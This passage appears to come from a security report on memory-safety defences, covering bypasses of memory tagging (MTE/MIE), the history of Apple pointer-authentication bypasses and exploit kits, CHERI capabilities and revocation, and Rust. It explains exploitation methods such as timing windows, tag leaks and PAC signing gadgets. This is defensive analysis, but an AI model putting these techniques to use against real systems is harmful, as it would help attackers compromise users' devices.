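In asynchronous mode, a bad access is not reported until the thread that made it (one of the parallel strands of a running program) next enters the kernel. Brand showed two ways to exploit this delay. The first targets programs that handle their own crashes internally, as Chrome did. An attacker who has already corrupted the program's memory can change the data the crash handler relies on, so that it treats the tag fault as harmless and lets the program continue. The second keeps the offending thread out of the kernel and uses a different thread for the steps that need the kernel. He demonstrated both on a planted bug in Duktape, a small JavaScript interpreter.

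The interval is short, and Brand worked out roughly how short. On the system he tested, a timer interrupted the program every 4 milliseconds and took it into the kernel. If the attack begins at a random point in that cycle and lasts *t* milliseconds, the timer catches it with probability *t*/4. An attacker who wants to succeed 95% of the time therefore has about 0.2 milliseconds:

0.2 / 4 = 0.05

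Brand's crash-handler attack needed about 0.076 milliseconds, which gives a failure rate of about 2% by the same formula. He ran it against a simple interpreter with a bug he had designed himself. An exploit against a network service would also have to finish within a single command, since such services enter the kernel between commands to read and write data. A script engine or a parser for a complicated file format lets the attacker do much more before the process enters the kernel.

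Synchronous mode closes these routes, and Brand expected few others to survive it. He did find one weakness in how Linux handled memory accesses that the kernel makes on a program's behalf. When a program passed the kernel a pointer with the wrong tag, the kernel returned an error code instead of killing the program. Most programs treat such an error as routine and try again, so an attacker could keep guessing. In Brand's demonstration, seven reads failed and the eighth succeeded. In asynchronous mode, the kernel did not detect these tag mismatches. Apple says that its kernel now follows an app's tag rules when acting on the app's behalf.

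Late detection is even weaker inside the kernel. Brand observed that a kernel probably has to be able to clear the fault flag, so an attacker with some control of the kernel could clear it too. He added that a single memory write might turn off the kernel's checking entirely.

These attacks don't apply to MIE, which is always synchronous, but they remain relevant to Android. Brand understood that Android was considering having a separate process handle tag faults, which would defeat the crash-handler attack but not the one that uses a second thread. An attacker needs to know how the operating system delivers faults and must have a bug powerful enough to do everything in one short burst.

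### Bugs that produce no mismatch

Overflows inside a single allocation never make the two tags differ, and type confusion can also leave them matching. Suppose the chat server mistakes a live file-transfer record for a user record. The pointer has the right tag, but the server reads the transfer's fields as a name, a status pointer and an administrator number. If the attacker controls the field that the server takes for a pointer, the server treats the attacker's data as an address. Tagging detects the confusion only if the record is smaller than the server expects and the server reads past its end.

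An attacker often has to combine the confusion with another weakness. A forged status pointer still needs the right tag for whatever it points to, so the attacker would aim it at untagged data or leak a tag first. The attacker could also avoid forging a pointer and change a value in the record itself, as in a data-only attack.

Memory tagging can also miss reuse of memory within a program. If a program takes one large block from the allocator and divides it among its own objects, the whole block has one tag, so an old pointer into it stays valid after the program gives the space to something else. The Linux kernel deliberately allows access to freed objects in some regions so that several processors can read shared data quickly. Brand notes that memory tagging could not protect those regions in the kernel at the time.

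Vendors can't fix these bugs by improving the tag hardware, because it already works as intended. Developers can tag more finely, for example by making a program's own memory pools assign a tag to each object, but no finer than one granule. Apple's type-separating allocators don't prevent the confusion of live objects either, because they control where an object is placed, not how the program later reads it. The attacker's main skill here is recognising, among many flaws, the few in which every bad access stays inside memory the pointer is allowed to reach.

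### Porous defence or strict filter?

The known bypasses could mean that attackers can often get past memory tagging. Two bugs in the same Mali driver, reported 13 months apart, each let an ordinary app take over a phone with kernel tagging switched on. Researchers have demonstrated tag leaks on consumer hardware, and Brand considers known-tag bypasses highly likely when a local attacker targets the kernel. Brand concludes that speculative leaks will persist, so tagging will not end memory-corruption exploits.

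It could also mean that tagging makes most bugs unusable and leaves attackers to look for rare ones. In the same assessment, Brand calls MTE by far the most promising option for software in C and C++. GitHub's researcher, who had just bypassed MTE, expects it to "render many memory corruption vulnerabilities unexploitable". Apple's attackers could not restore their old exploit chains by swapping in new bugs, which suggests that bugs were no longer interchangeable.

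Which reading fits better depends on where the attacker starts. An attacker with code already running on an Android phone can time the cache, call the GPU driver and retry, so the porous reading is closer to the truth in that case. A remote attacker who gets one attempt at an app with synchronous checking can do almost none of this, which favours the filter reading. The evidence for the remote case is thinner, consisting mainly of Brand's estimates, which he calls subjective, and Apple's account of its own product. The AI-assisted exploit on the M5, which a later section covers, began with a foothold on the machine, so it is evidence about the local case.

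Published bypasses are also little evidence of how many bugs remain exploitable under tagging. Researchers write up the bug that worked, and seldom the ones they abandoned because a tag check blocked them. Microsoft's breakdown of its flaws by type doesn't supply that number either, because it doesn't show which flaws an attacker could build into a full exploit. A better measurement would start with a set of bugs chosen without regard to tagging, give skilled attackers the same time on each with tagging on and off, and count how many remained usable. If only a few did, the effort an attack took would depend heavily on how quickly the attacker could find another bug of the right kind.

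## What does Apple's experience with pointer authentication predict?

Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) is too new to have much of a record, but attackers have been targeting an earlier Apple defence, pointer authentication (PAC), for eight years. Like MIE, PAC is a mitigation that relies on the processor, which signs pointers so that an altered one fails when it is used. Apple introduced it in September 2018 with the A12 chip in the iPhone XS.

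### A signature in the pointer's spare bits

PAC, like memory tagging, uses pointer bits that addresses don't need. Before a program stores a pointer, an instruction computes a short cryptographic signature from the pointer, a secret 128-bit key and a context value, and puts the signature in the spare bits. Before the program uses the pointer, another instruction recomputes the signature and compares the two. In Arm's first version, a mismatch only made the pointer unusable, so the program crashed only if it then tried to use the pointer. According to *LIPPEN* (2026), a paper on encrypting pointers, later versions can raise a fault during the check.

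Pointer authentication keys are stored in processor registers that ordinary programs can't read. Azad (2019) worked out that signatures on Apple's A12 chip were 24 bits long, so a blind guess succeeds about once in 16.8 million attempts, compared with one in 16 for a memory tag.

The context value ties a signature to one use. Apple signs a function's return address together with the place where the program stores it, so a signed return address copied from elsewhere fails the check. For ordinary function pointers, Apple sets the context to zero, so a signed pointer still passes the check when copied elsewhere. An attacker can therefore reuse these pointers, but only to reach functions for which the program already holds signed pointers.

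On the chat server, PAC would protect the address of the logout function. The attacker could overwrite it, but without a valid signature the server would crash instead of jumping to code the attacker chose. The administrator number has no signature because it isn't a pointer, so the data-only attack still works. The status pointer would probably be unsigned too, since Apple's list of signed items consists mostly of code pointers and a few pointers that lead to them. The attacker could therefore still build a primitive for reading and writing memory. *arm64e* (McCall and Bougacha, 2019), a talk on compiler support for PAC, claims only "limited data integrity" for it.

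### The public record since 2018

Azad wanted to know whether an attacker who could already read and write kernel memory could also forge signatures. He considered stealing the keys, signing kernel pointers from an ordinary program and swapping one key for another, but found no systematic break in Apple's design. He succeeded through a flaw in one kernel routine, which checked a pointer's signature and then replaced it with a new one. A failed check didn't stop the kernel, so the routine went on to produce a value from which Azad could work out the correct signature.

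He reported this on 30 December 2018, but a test version of iOS 12.1.3 that Apple had released 11 days earlier already contained a fix, so he suspects that someone else found the flaw first. The fix left a slower route, because the kernel still didn't crash after a wrong guess. Azad measured 256 calls to the routine in 13.2 milliseconds on the older version, which gives a time for trying every signature:

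2²⁴ / 256 × 13.2 ms ≈ 865 seconds, or about 14 minutes

By February 2019 Azad had reported five bypasses to Apple. That August, Team Pangu, a Chinese group known for iPhone exploits, presented another. Black Hat's *Attacking iPhone XS Max* (2019) attributes it to an old kernel bug. A year later, Azad's *iOS Kernel PAC, One Year Later* (2020) described five new bypasses on iOS 13.3. Some relied on kernel code that read values from memory just before signing them, which gave an attacker time to change them. Others relied on a signature that was valid for two purposes, so an attacker could obtain it for one and use it for the other. Azad complained that Apple had fixed his earlier examples without fixing the underlying problem.

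The 2022 PACMAN attack found signatures with the same kind of crash-free timing test that researchers later used to leak memory tags. *LIPPEN* reports that this takes 2.94 minutes on Apple's M1 chip. Apple has since acknowledged that its original PAC implementation leaked valid signatures in this way, and cites that experience when explaining how it designed MIE to keep tags secret.

Other bypasses came to light through real attacks. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.4.1 and iPadOS 18.4.1* (2025) lists a PAC bypass, CVE-2025-31201, that attackers had reportedly used against specific people. Google Threat Intelligence Group later found two kits for attacking iPhones, which it describes in *Coruna* (2026) and *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026).

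| Public date | Time since the A12 | Bypass | Weakness | Apple's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019, reported December 2018 | 5 months, 3 to the report | Azad's first kernel bypass | Kernel re-signed a pointer after a failed check | Mostly fixed in iOS 12.1.3 |
| August 2019 | 11 months | Team Pangu's kernel bypass | Implementation bug | Still unfixed in iOS 12.1.4 |
| August 2020 | 1 year 11 months | Azad's five kernel bypasses on iOS 13.3 | Unsafe signing, and signatures valid for two purposes | Not given in the talk |
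| 2022 | Just under 4 years | PACMAN, on the M1 | Timing leak while the processor runs ahead | Not known for the M1; Arm later specified checks without a measurable difference |
| April 2025 | 6 years 7 months | CVE-2025-31201, reportedly used in an attack | Undisclosed; attacker needs read and write access | Removed the faulty code in iOS 18.4.1 |
| March 2026, first captured February 2025 | 7 years 6 months, 6 years 5 months to capture | Coruna's five browser bypasses | Undisclosed | No known fix versions or CVE numbers |
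| March 2026, in use by November 2025 | 7 years 6 months, 7 years 2 months to first known use | DarkSword's CVE-2026-20700 | Flaw in dyld, which loads shared code into programs | iOS 26.3 |

In the cases where the weakness is public, attackers bypassed pointer authentication without breaking the cryptography. They got the system to sign a value for them, found a path that skipped the check, or learned the signature from timing. *Apple PAC Four Years Later* (Zec, 2023) also found that most research on Apple's PAC concerned software bypasses.

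### Did bypassing PAC become a separate stage?

Groß (2020), of Project Zero, explained one exploit for Apple's Safari browser in three posts. The first covered the bug, the second a reliable read and write primitive, and the third the mitigations he still had to bypass to run code. Two of his mitigation bypasses had their own CVE numbers, and Apple fixed them in a later release than the bug.

Coruna was built the same way, at larger scale. It checked the phone's model and iOS version, loaded a matching browser exploit, and then loaded a PAC bypass. Google lists 23 exploits in the kit: five that gain read and write access in the browser, five browser PAC bypasses, two sandbox escapes, six kernel exploits and five bypasses of Apple's protection for the kernel's page tables. Ten of the 23 therefore existed only to defeat mitigations that act after the attacker has corrupted memory. The kernel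 exploits also carried modules for bypassing PAC in the kernel.

The PAC bypasses were also reusable. DarkSword's operators paired the same bypass with two different bugs in Safari's JavaScript engine. WASOC's *Apple Active Exploit Chain DarkSword* (2026), an advisory from Western Australia's government security centre, shows that Apple fixed one of those bugs in iOS 18.6 and the other in 18.7.3 and 26.2, but the bypass only in 26.3. An attacker who lost one browser bug could replace it with another and keep the rest of the exploit chain.

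In 2019 Azad thought Apple could harden PAC until strong bypasses became rare. Public reports of bypasses became less frequent, but Coruna's browser bypasses covered every major iOS version from 13 to 17, up to 17.2.1. Either bypasses weren't rare, or well-funded attackers could still find enough of them.

### Did attackers switch to data-only methods?

Kernel attackers had to change their methods less than one might expect. Azad (2020) reviewed the iOS kernel exploits of the preceding years and found that nearly all of them worked towards the kernel task port, an access right that lets an ordinary program read and write kernel memory. An attacker who has it can do a great deal without running new code in the kernel. In his conference talk, Azad called a kernel PAC bypass the "cherry-on-top" for someone trying to gain privileges, and suggested that sellers might charge extra for it, perhaps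 for customers whose older spyware needed to call kernel functions.

Attackers still diverted the flow of execution in the browser. Both kits included PAC bypasses for that stage, presumably because the attacker had to call system functions to attack the next part of the phone. Some attackers did change what kind of code they ran. According to *How Browser Exploits Work*, by the training company 8kSec, the whole DarkSword chain is JavaScript, with no injected machine code. 8kSec's *Inside the DarkSword Kernel Escalation* adds that the PAC bypass stayed inside code that the browser engine had already signed.

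Apple's experience only partly supports the prediction by Chen and colleagues that attackers would turn to corrupting data once defences blocked control-flow hijacking. Attackers did so when reading and writing memory was enough for their purpose, but when they still needed to run functions, they bypassed pointer authentication.

### Did attacks become more expensive?

PAC made many bugs useless to attackers, even though it protects only part of memory. Most of the bypasses above start from read and write access. Some bugs only let an attacker hijack one code pointer, which isn't enough to attempt a bypass. If the chat server used the stale record only to call its logout function, PAC would limit the attacker to causing a crash.

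Team Pangu reported that PAC had made many of its own kernel bugs unexploitable on the iPhone XS. Azad's talk also credits PAC with forcing attackers to use better bugs. *Everything has Changed in iOS 14, but Jailbreak is Eternal* (Black Hat, 2021) reports that the first real iOS 14 jailbreak (an exploit that frees a phone from Apple's restrictions) took more than five months to appear, whereas earlier releases were exploited quickly. But iOS 14 combined new PAC protections for data pointers with other defences, such as a more strictly separated kernel heap, so PAC's share of that delay is unknown.

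Exploit prices are harder to interpret, because they depend on how many exploits are on offer and how many customers want them, as well as on the work each one takes. *An Apple a Day Keeps the Exploiter Away*, a 2022 conference paper, notes that the exploit broker Zerodium was paying more for an Android attack that needed no click than for the iPhone equivalent, but argues that Apple's security was improving quickly.

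Later users may have needed less effort to exploit iPhones. Google first captured parts of the Coruna exploit kit in February 2025, when a surveillance vendor's customer was using it. Google then found the same kit being used by a suspected Russian espionage group, and finally on fake Chinese finance websites that stole cryptocurrency. Google doesn't know how the kit changed hands. PAC probably made iPhone exploits harder to develop, but once someone had developed them, criminals with much less skill could use them.

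### How well does PAC's history carry over to MIE?

In May 2026, about eight months after Apple launched MIE, the security company Calif announced what it believed to be the first public macOS kernel exploit on a chip with MIE, the M5. The first public bypass of PAC was reported privately three months after PAC launched and published after five. By that measure, MIE lasted somewhat longer.

The two events aren't equivalent, though. Azad's bypass started with the read and write access that an ordinary kernel exploit provides, and added the ability to run code. Calif's exploit started from an ordinary user account and ended with full administrative control. The closer match from 2018 is the kernel exploit that gave Azad his read and write access. He shared it on 18 December and ran it on an iPhone XR, another A12 phone. By that measure, the gap is three months for PAC and eight for MIE.

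PAC acts late in an exploit and MIE acts early, which matters for forecasting. Attackers can reuse a PAC bypass in different exploits because they already have a standard primitive when they need the bypass. Under MIE, they have to get past the tag checks while building that primitive, and Apple claims that when MIE breaks one step, attackers can't reuse most of the rest. If that holds, each MIE bypass will tend to work only with a particular bug, and a kit like Coruna will be harder to keep up to date. A reliable tag leak would change this, because attackers could reuse it as DarkSword's operators reused their PAC bypass. Calif, which held back the details until Apple had a fix, did not say in its announcement whether its exploit defeated a tag check or used bugs that never caused a mismatch.

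The eight months may also reflect when somebody looked more than how hard the defence was to beat. Calif found its bugs on 25 April, had a working exploit on 1 May, and says it discovered its attack path by accident. Azad reported his PAC bypass 12 days after sharing the kernel exploit it relied on. In both cases the final stretch of work was short compared with the time since launch, though each drew on earlier research.

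Both cases come from one vendor that controls its chips and its software, so they may not show much about how quickly attackers would bypass a defence on Android or a cloud server. Two cases are also too few to show a trend. The M5 exploit was a local attack, whereas MIE was built mainly to stop remote attacks on iPhones. The Calif team also used Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and Azad had no equivalent in 2018. If the model saved much time, MIE is stronger relative to PAC than eight months against three suggests, but the next defence will face attackers who have such help from the first day.

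Secret bypasses are a bigger problem for the comparison. Coruna's oldest exploits target iOS 13, from September 2019, and Google first captured part of the kit more than five years later. Outsiders don't know when its developers wrote each bypass, and some may have been written long after the iOS version they attack. A forecaster should therefore treat the date of the first public bypass as the latest possible date for the first bypass. Years without a public report of a bypass in real attacks would be only weak evidence that there had been none.

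Given those limits, a reasonable forecast is that the first public bypass of Apple's next defence of this kind will appear three to 18 months after launch. The lower end is PAC's quickest case, and the upper end is roughly double MIE's time, since two cases can't rule out a slower one. AI assistance makes the earlier half of that range more likely. The same record is much less useful for forecasting remote attacks on a phone with MIE, for which the first public evidence could plausibly appear one to seven years after launch.

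## What does CHERI stop, and what does it leave?

Memory tagging and pointer authentication each rely on a secret, and attackers have bypassed them partly by learning it. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) changes what a pointer is and has no secret to learn. The research institute SRI International and the University of Cambridge began work on it in 2010 with money from DARPA, the US defence department's research agency.

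### A pointer that carries its own limits

On an ordinary processor a pointer is only a number, so any code in a program can use a number it computes as an address. On a CHERI processor, every read, write and jump needs a CHERI capability, a hardware-protected pointer with its own bounds and permissions. On 64-bit machines, half of a CHERI capability's 128 bits hold the address, and the other half hold the compressed bounds, the permissions (such as read, write or execute) and a type. A separate validity bit shows whether those 128 bits are a genuine CHERI capability. The processor keeps this bit where programs can't address it, and clears it whenever ordinary data overwrites any part of the CHERI capability in memory.

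A program can make a new CHERI capability only from one it already has, and the new one can't have wider bounds or more permissions than the original. Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) describes how the operating system gives the memory allocator a capability for a large region, which the allocator narrows so that each pointer it returns covers exactly one object.

Suppose the chat server asks for a 64-byte buffer and the allocator finds room at address 4096. The pointer it returns has bounds from 4096 up to, but not including, 4160. The processor checks each address against these bounds, so a read at 4159 succeeds, but a read at 4160, one byte past the end, faults every time, whatever is stored there.

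Suppose the attacker knows that another user's record starts at address 4160 and writes that number over a pointer stored in memory. The write clears the pointer's validity bit, so the processor faults when the server follows the pointer. Converting an integer to a pointer in code also fails, because the result's validity bit is not set. To reach 4160, the attacker needs a valid CHERI capability whose bounds include it.

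Memory tagging catches an access to a distant block only with some probability, and an attacker who learns the tag can defeat it. CHERI checks near and distant accesses in the same way, and it can also catch overflows that stay within a granule, which tagging misses. Microsoft argues that probabilistic defences have not lasted, because attackers leak the secret and turn a small chance of success into a large one.

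CHERI also makes the attacker's usual search for an address leak pointless. Joly and Amar (2021), two Microsoft security researchers, explain in their talk *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* that CHERI's designers assumed an attacker who already knows the whole memory layout. Leaks of passwords and keys still matter. So do crashes, because CHERI turns most failed attacks into a fault, and an attacker who can't take over the chat server may still crash it.

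### What attackers can still do with genuine pointers

Joly and Amar attacked a version of JavaScriptCore, the JavaScript engine in Apple's Safari browser, built for CHERI. They first exploited a real bug in which the engine used stack memory before initializing it. They couldn't put a forged pointer there, but they could make legitimate code leave behind a genuine pointer to an object of the wrong type. The engine then confused the two types and read past the end of an object.

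CHERI should have stopped that last read, but the engine's own allocator for JavaScript objects had left each pointer with bounds of 16 KB instead of narrowing them to a single object. A development version of the engine fixed this. The processor enforces whatever bounds the software sets, so a program that manages its own memory can weaken CHERI much as it can weaken tagging.

For the second attack, the researchers added their own use-after-free bug because they found no known flaw that suited the early CHERI build. The bug gave them access to a large part of the stack. They moved genuine pointers instead of forging them, which works because C's standard routines for copying memory preserve validity bits. By following one pointer to the next, they reached a system function and ran a command. The command only sent a network ping, but running it showed that they could execute code on a CHERI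 system with a planted bug.

Both attacks were harder than on an ordinary processor. The usual primitive for reading and writing any address would require a CHERI capability covering the whole address space, which an allocator has no need to create. A primitive can therefore reach only the objects that existing pointers reach. Some type confusion remains possible, since a program can't use plain data as a pointer but can still use a pointer to one type as a pointer to another.

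Like tagging, CHERI doesn't stop overflows inside a single record by default, because the bounds cover the whole object. When the chat server's overlong display name overwrites the status pointer, it clears the pointer's validity bit and makes the pointer unusable. But the administrator number is plain data with no such protection, so the data-only attack works as long as the server doesn't use the status pointer first.

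A compiler option can narrow the bounds to one field, which would stop this overflow at the end of the name. Developers have to turn it on, and it conflicts with the common C practice of taking a pointer to one field and stepping back from it to the surrounding record. *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that programmers mark such places in the kernel by hand so that the compiler keeps the wider bounds.

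### Revoking pointers to freed memory

A CHERI capability has bounds, but freeing the memory it points to doesn't by itself invalidate it. When the chat server frees a departed user's record, the old pointer in the list of open transfers stays valid. If the allocator immediately reused that memory for the attacker's message, the forged status pointer in the message would fail, but the forged administrator number would work.

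Cornucopia, a software system for CHERI, uses revocation to stop old pointers from reaching reused memory. When a program frees memory, the allocator quarantines it and marks it in a table. Later, the kernel scans the program's memory for pointers. Validity bits identify exactly which values are pointers, and each pointer's bounds show which allocation it came from. The kernel invalidates every pointer into quarantined memory, and only then may the allocator reuse the space.

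A simple version of this scan would freeze the program for several seconds. Microsoft points out that around 80% of heap allocations hold text, images or other data without pointers, so the scan can skip any page the program has never written a CHERI capability to. Cornucopia also does most of its scanning while the program runs, then pauses the program to finish the last pages. Its successor, Cornucopia Reloaded, shortens the pause. If the program loads a pointer from a page the scan hasn't reached, the processor interrupts the program so the kernel can check the page first.

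An old pointer still works until the scan is complete. *PoisonCap* (2026), a paper from a group that includes CHERI researchers at Cambridge, therefore describes Cornucopia Reloaded as protection against use after reallocation, which is weaker than protection against use after free. Before the scan finishes, the chat server might read the departed user's old details and act on an out-of-date administrator number. But the attacker can't put a new message in that space, so the bug loses most of its usefulness to them.

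Researchers proposed several ways to close the window in 2026. *PoisonCap* marks freed memory so that any access fails immediately, and reports no additional slowdown over a Cornucopia system that already clears memory before reuse. *CHERI-D* stores an identifier alongside each object, so the processor can recognise a pointer to an object that no longer exists. It caught all 2,422 use-after-free and double-free cases in Juliet, a collection of small flawed programs from the US standards agency NIST. Both designs require hardware changes.

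Scanning also has drawbacks, which include delayed reuse of memory and sometimes frequent scans, according to *CHERI-D Reincarnate* (2026), a draft follow-up. *PICASSO* (2026) calls scanning the "most contested aspect" of CHERI. Revocation doesn't cover objects on the stack or objects that a program sets up permanently when it starts. Li and colleagues also found that CheriBSD, the CHERI version of the FreeBSD operating system, had no revocation in its kernel. Kernels allocate and free memory very often (Linux does so for every network packet), and Li and colleagues consider it unclear whether a practical scheme is possible there.

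### How many known bugs would CHERI have stopped?

The best-known estimate comes from *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (Joly, ElSherei and Amar, 2020), Microsoft's first public assessment of the design. The paper reviewed all the memory-safety vulnerabilities reported to Microsoft in 2019 and concluded that CHERI would have deterministically stopped at least two thirds of them. The estimate assumes that other mitigations work alongside CHERI, and it is theoretical because the team judged the reports on paper and did its practical testing on an emulator.

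According to Microsoft's 2022 post, bounds checking plus existing mitigations would have stopped about 43% of the 2019 reports, and adding heap revocation, which was still in development, would have raised the share to almost 70%. The difference is close to the 26% share of use-after-free bugs in the Microsoft breakdown that Ampere's engineers cited. A system with CHERI's bounds checking but no revocation should therefore not be credited with the two-thirds figure.

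Li and colleagues ran a similar exercise on 439 flaws in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels, with at least two people classifying each flaw. They also considered a subset of 234 Linux flaws from an earlier study of Rust.

| Set of flaws | Stopped without revocation | Stopped with revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's 2019 reports | About 43% | Almost 70% |
| 439 Linux and FreeBSD kernel flaws | 35% | 61% |
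| 234 Linux flaws from the Rust study | 38% | 70% |

The kernel figures somewhat overstate CHERI's benefit. Of the 267 flaws that Li and colleagues count as stopped, 60 are uses of an invalid pointer, most often a null pointer. Such bugs often crash on an ordinary processor too, so CHERI may change little for the attacker. If those 60 are not counted as stopped, CHERI with revocation stops 207 of the 439 flaws, or 47%.

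The 172 flaws that CHERI doesn't stop include 36 failures of access control, 31 reads of memory the kernel had not initialized, and 14 double frees, in which the kernel frees the same memory twice. Many of the rest only hang or crash the machine. CHERI doesn't stop logic bugs because the kernel uses valid pointers while doing something it should refuse.

Some kernel code also has to work with very wide bounds. Li and colleagues counted 401 places in CheriBSD that use a shortcut to a region covering all physical memory. Developers had limited 107 of them to a single page. The other 294 bring to mind the flaws in the Mali graphics driver, which let attackers bypass memory tagging through physical pages. CHERI checks the main processor's reads and writes, so it probably wouldn't have caught the graphics processor's access in the first of those attacks.

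### Dividing a program into compartments

CHERI can also limit the damage from bugs it doesn't stop, by dividing a program into compartments. A compartment can reach only the memory covered by the capabilities it holds or can load using them. The chat server could put the code that decodes profile pictures in a compartment with access to one picture and one output buffer. An attacker who took over the decoder could then corrupt the picture but not read the user records.

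Browsers already isolate risky code in separate processes, but processes use a lot of resources, and even the most carefully divided programs typically have only a handful of parts. According to Microsoft, creating a CHERI compartment can take as little as one request for memory. Compartments also share data efficiently, because one can pass another a pointer to a few bytes instead of sharing a whole page.

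This convenience is risky because a pointer gives its recipient access to everything reachable from it. In one of Microsoft's examples, one line of C joins two linked lists. If only the first list belongs to the compartment, the line gives the compartment access to memory it should not be able to access. If only the second list belongs to the compartment, trusted code may later follow pointers that the attacker controls.

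In *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux*, Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues (2026) tested compartment boundaries on Arm's Morello board. They assumed the attacker already controlled a library inside the program, for instance because someone had tampered with it before the developer installed it. The library could call common system functions but had to escape its compartment without forging a pointer. All four attacks worked on Morello Linux, which has few built-in defences for compartments.

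CheriBSD stopped two of the four, one by giving each library its own stack and the other by revocation. The remaining two worked with both defences on. In one, the system's function for loading libraries returned an internal record that contained pointers into every loaded library and the main program. In the other, the allocator handed out memory that still held pointers from another compartment. The team used the first of these to read the main program's private encryption key, but they had first found its general location with a debugger.

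Guzairov and colleagues blame the operating systems rather than the architecture, and their suggested repairs are fairly simple. The loader could seal its record, which makes the pointers unusable to anyone without the right key, and the allocator could clear memory before reusing it. CheriBSD's compartments were also still experimental. But a single leaked pointer was enough to give an attacker access to almost the whole program, and developers would have to check for such leaks in every function that crosses a boundary. To find one, an attacker needs to trace which code holds which pointers, and can almost entirely ignore memory layout.

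### Speed and porting

Microsoft thinks security technologies that slow programs by more than 5% rarely spread, a stricter threshold than the 10% that Szekeres and colleagues suggested. Arm's Morello, a research chip with four 2.5 GHz cores adapted from the Neoverse N1 server design, was meant to show whether CHERI could meet the 5% limit. Because Arm changed the original core as little as possible, Microsoft expected Morello to show the upper limit of CHERI's slowdown. The first boards shipped in January 2022, and they also give testers of AI models real CHERI hardware, as a later section discusses.

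Much of that overhead comes from larger pointers. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* includes measurements on Morello and concludes that doubling pointer size halves useful cache capacity for programs that mostly follow pointers. Programs that mainly process text or images should be affected much less. Revocation adds further overhead, which depends on how quickly a program frees memory.

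Existing C and C++ programs also need recompiling, and usually some small changes. A common change is replacing an integer type that stores a pointer with one big enough to hold a CHERI capability. The changes are manageable even in a kernel. Li and colleagues found that the main work of converting the FreeBSD kernel took seven months and changed 16,850 lines, while a typical device driver needed only a few changed lines. But this followed about seven years of work on support for ordinary CHERI programs, and adding revocation for those programs meant changing another 10,283 lines.

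### CHERI in 2026

CHERI's first commercial market is small embedded devices. CHERIoT, which Microsoft Research developed, is a version for microcontrollers, the simple processors in sensors and industrial equipment. It protects freed memory and supports compartments (*CHERI under Fault Injection*, 2026). The project released version 1.0 of the design in November 2025 (CHERIoT, 2025). SCI Semiconductor, a British company, showed its first CHERIoT chips at a trade fair in March 2026 (Embedded Computing Design, 2026). By September it had orders worth more than £2 million and government contracts worth £7.7 million (Tech.eu, *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips*, 2026). These are small sums for the chip industry, and the company was still raising money to increase production.

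Other companies are preparing to use CHERI. OpenTitan (2026), an open-source project whose security chip ships in Chromebooks, plans to offer it as an option in the next version, so that customers with certified software don't have to change it. *Codasip Shifts Focus to Cyber-Resilient SoCs, Divests Low-End RISC-V Business* (Cox, 2026) reports that the processor designer Codasip is selling its low-end business to concentrate on CHERI.

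In *A new analysis of CVE vulnerabilities*, Shaw (2026) of Codasip concluded from recent trends in attacks that CHERI needs better temporal safety. The British government has supported CHERI, first through Digital Security by Design, the programme behind Morello, and now through an Accelerated CHERI Adoption Programme, in which SCI is a core supplier.

Most of these products build on RISC-V, an open processor architecture that any company can use. RISC-V International, which maintains it, is standardising a CHERI version, provisionally named Y, so that chips from different makers can run the same basic instructions. The standard was still a draft in May 2026, when developers added the first support for it to the main version of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools (LLVM's *Introduce initial support for RVY (CHERI)* (2026)). Until then, CHERI compilers had been separate copies of LLVM.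 *Upstream target support for CHERI-enabled architectures*, the proposal to merge them, estimates that the full merge will add about 40,000 lines.

None of these products is a main processor for a phone, PC or server. A RISC-V standard does little for those markets, which Arm and x86 dominate. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that developers don't want to modify software for an architecture that nobody sells, and that chip makers don't want to sell an architecture without software. A microcontroller maker can avoid this deadlock more easily, because one company often compiles everything that runs on the device. A phone or PC maker would have to persuade thousands of independent developers to rebuild their programs, or run old programs without most of the protection.

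Memory tagging weakens the case for that effort, since it already protects many existing programs with little more than a new allocator. CHERI's supporters can reply that rewriting old software in a safe language, the main alternative, is slower still. Filardo, Laurie and colleagues (2024), who include several of CHERI's developers, argue that CHERI "may offer the fastest path to widely deployed memory safety". That claim depends on a large chip maker adopting CHERI first. Even then, phones and servers would need efficient revocation in the kernel to get most of the benefit that Li and colleagues estimate.

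## How much do Rust and other memory-safe languages remove?

CHERI stops bad memory accesses while a program runs. The rules of memory-safe languages such as Rust keep most memory bugs out of the finished program. These languages work on existing processors, but somebody has to write the software in a new language.

### What Rust's compiler rejects

In Rust, every value has one owner, usually a variable, and the compiler adds code that frees the value when its owner goes out of scope. Programmers therefore rarely forget to free memory and can't free it twice. Other code can borrow the value through a reference, but the compiler rejects any program in which a reference could outlive the owner. At any moment, a value can have either many read-only references or one that can change it. This stops one part of a program from freeing or moving data while another part is still using it.

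The chat server's bug wouldn't compile in ordinary Rust, because the list of open transfers would hold a reference to a record that the logout code frees. The programmer would have to choose another design, such as shared ownership, which keeps the record in memory until the last transfer finishes with it. The attacker's message could then never take the record's place. But a transfer might still rely on the administrator number of someone who had logged out, because Rust doesn't check whether a program should still trust its data.

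Rust checks list indexes while the program runs, because the compiler can't determine in advance which item a user will ask for. Rust also rules out type confusion and reads of uninitialized memory. Java and Swift achieve much the same with more work at run time. Java frees memory only once the program can no longer reach it, and Swift counts the references to each object.

When a bounds check fails, a Rust program panics and normally stops. As with a CHERI fault, the attacker may still take a service offline but can't build a primitive from the failed access. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives an example from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Sumner's team had ported Bun to Rust from Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. A porting mistake exposed an old counting error, and the Rust version panicked instead of writing past the end of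 a block of memory. The same error would have corrupted memory in the Zig version on macOS and Linux, where the team had built it without bounds checks.

### How unsafe code and C bring the bugs back

Some code has to use raw pointers, for example to control hardware or to call a library written in C. Rust allows this inside blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer has to guarantee memory safety. Most of Rust's checks still apply in those blocks, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), a report on Google's use of the language. But an error in an unsafe block can corrupt memory anywhere in the program, including data that belongs to safe code. Java and Python have similar ways around their rules, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how its model finds and exploits software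 flaws.

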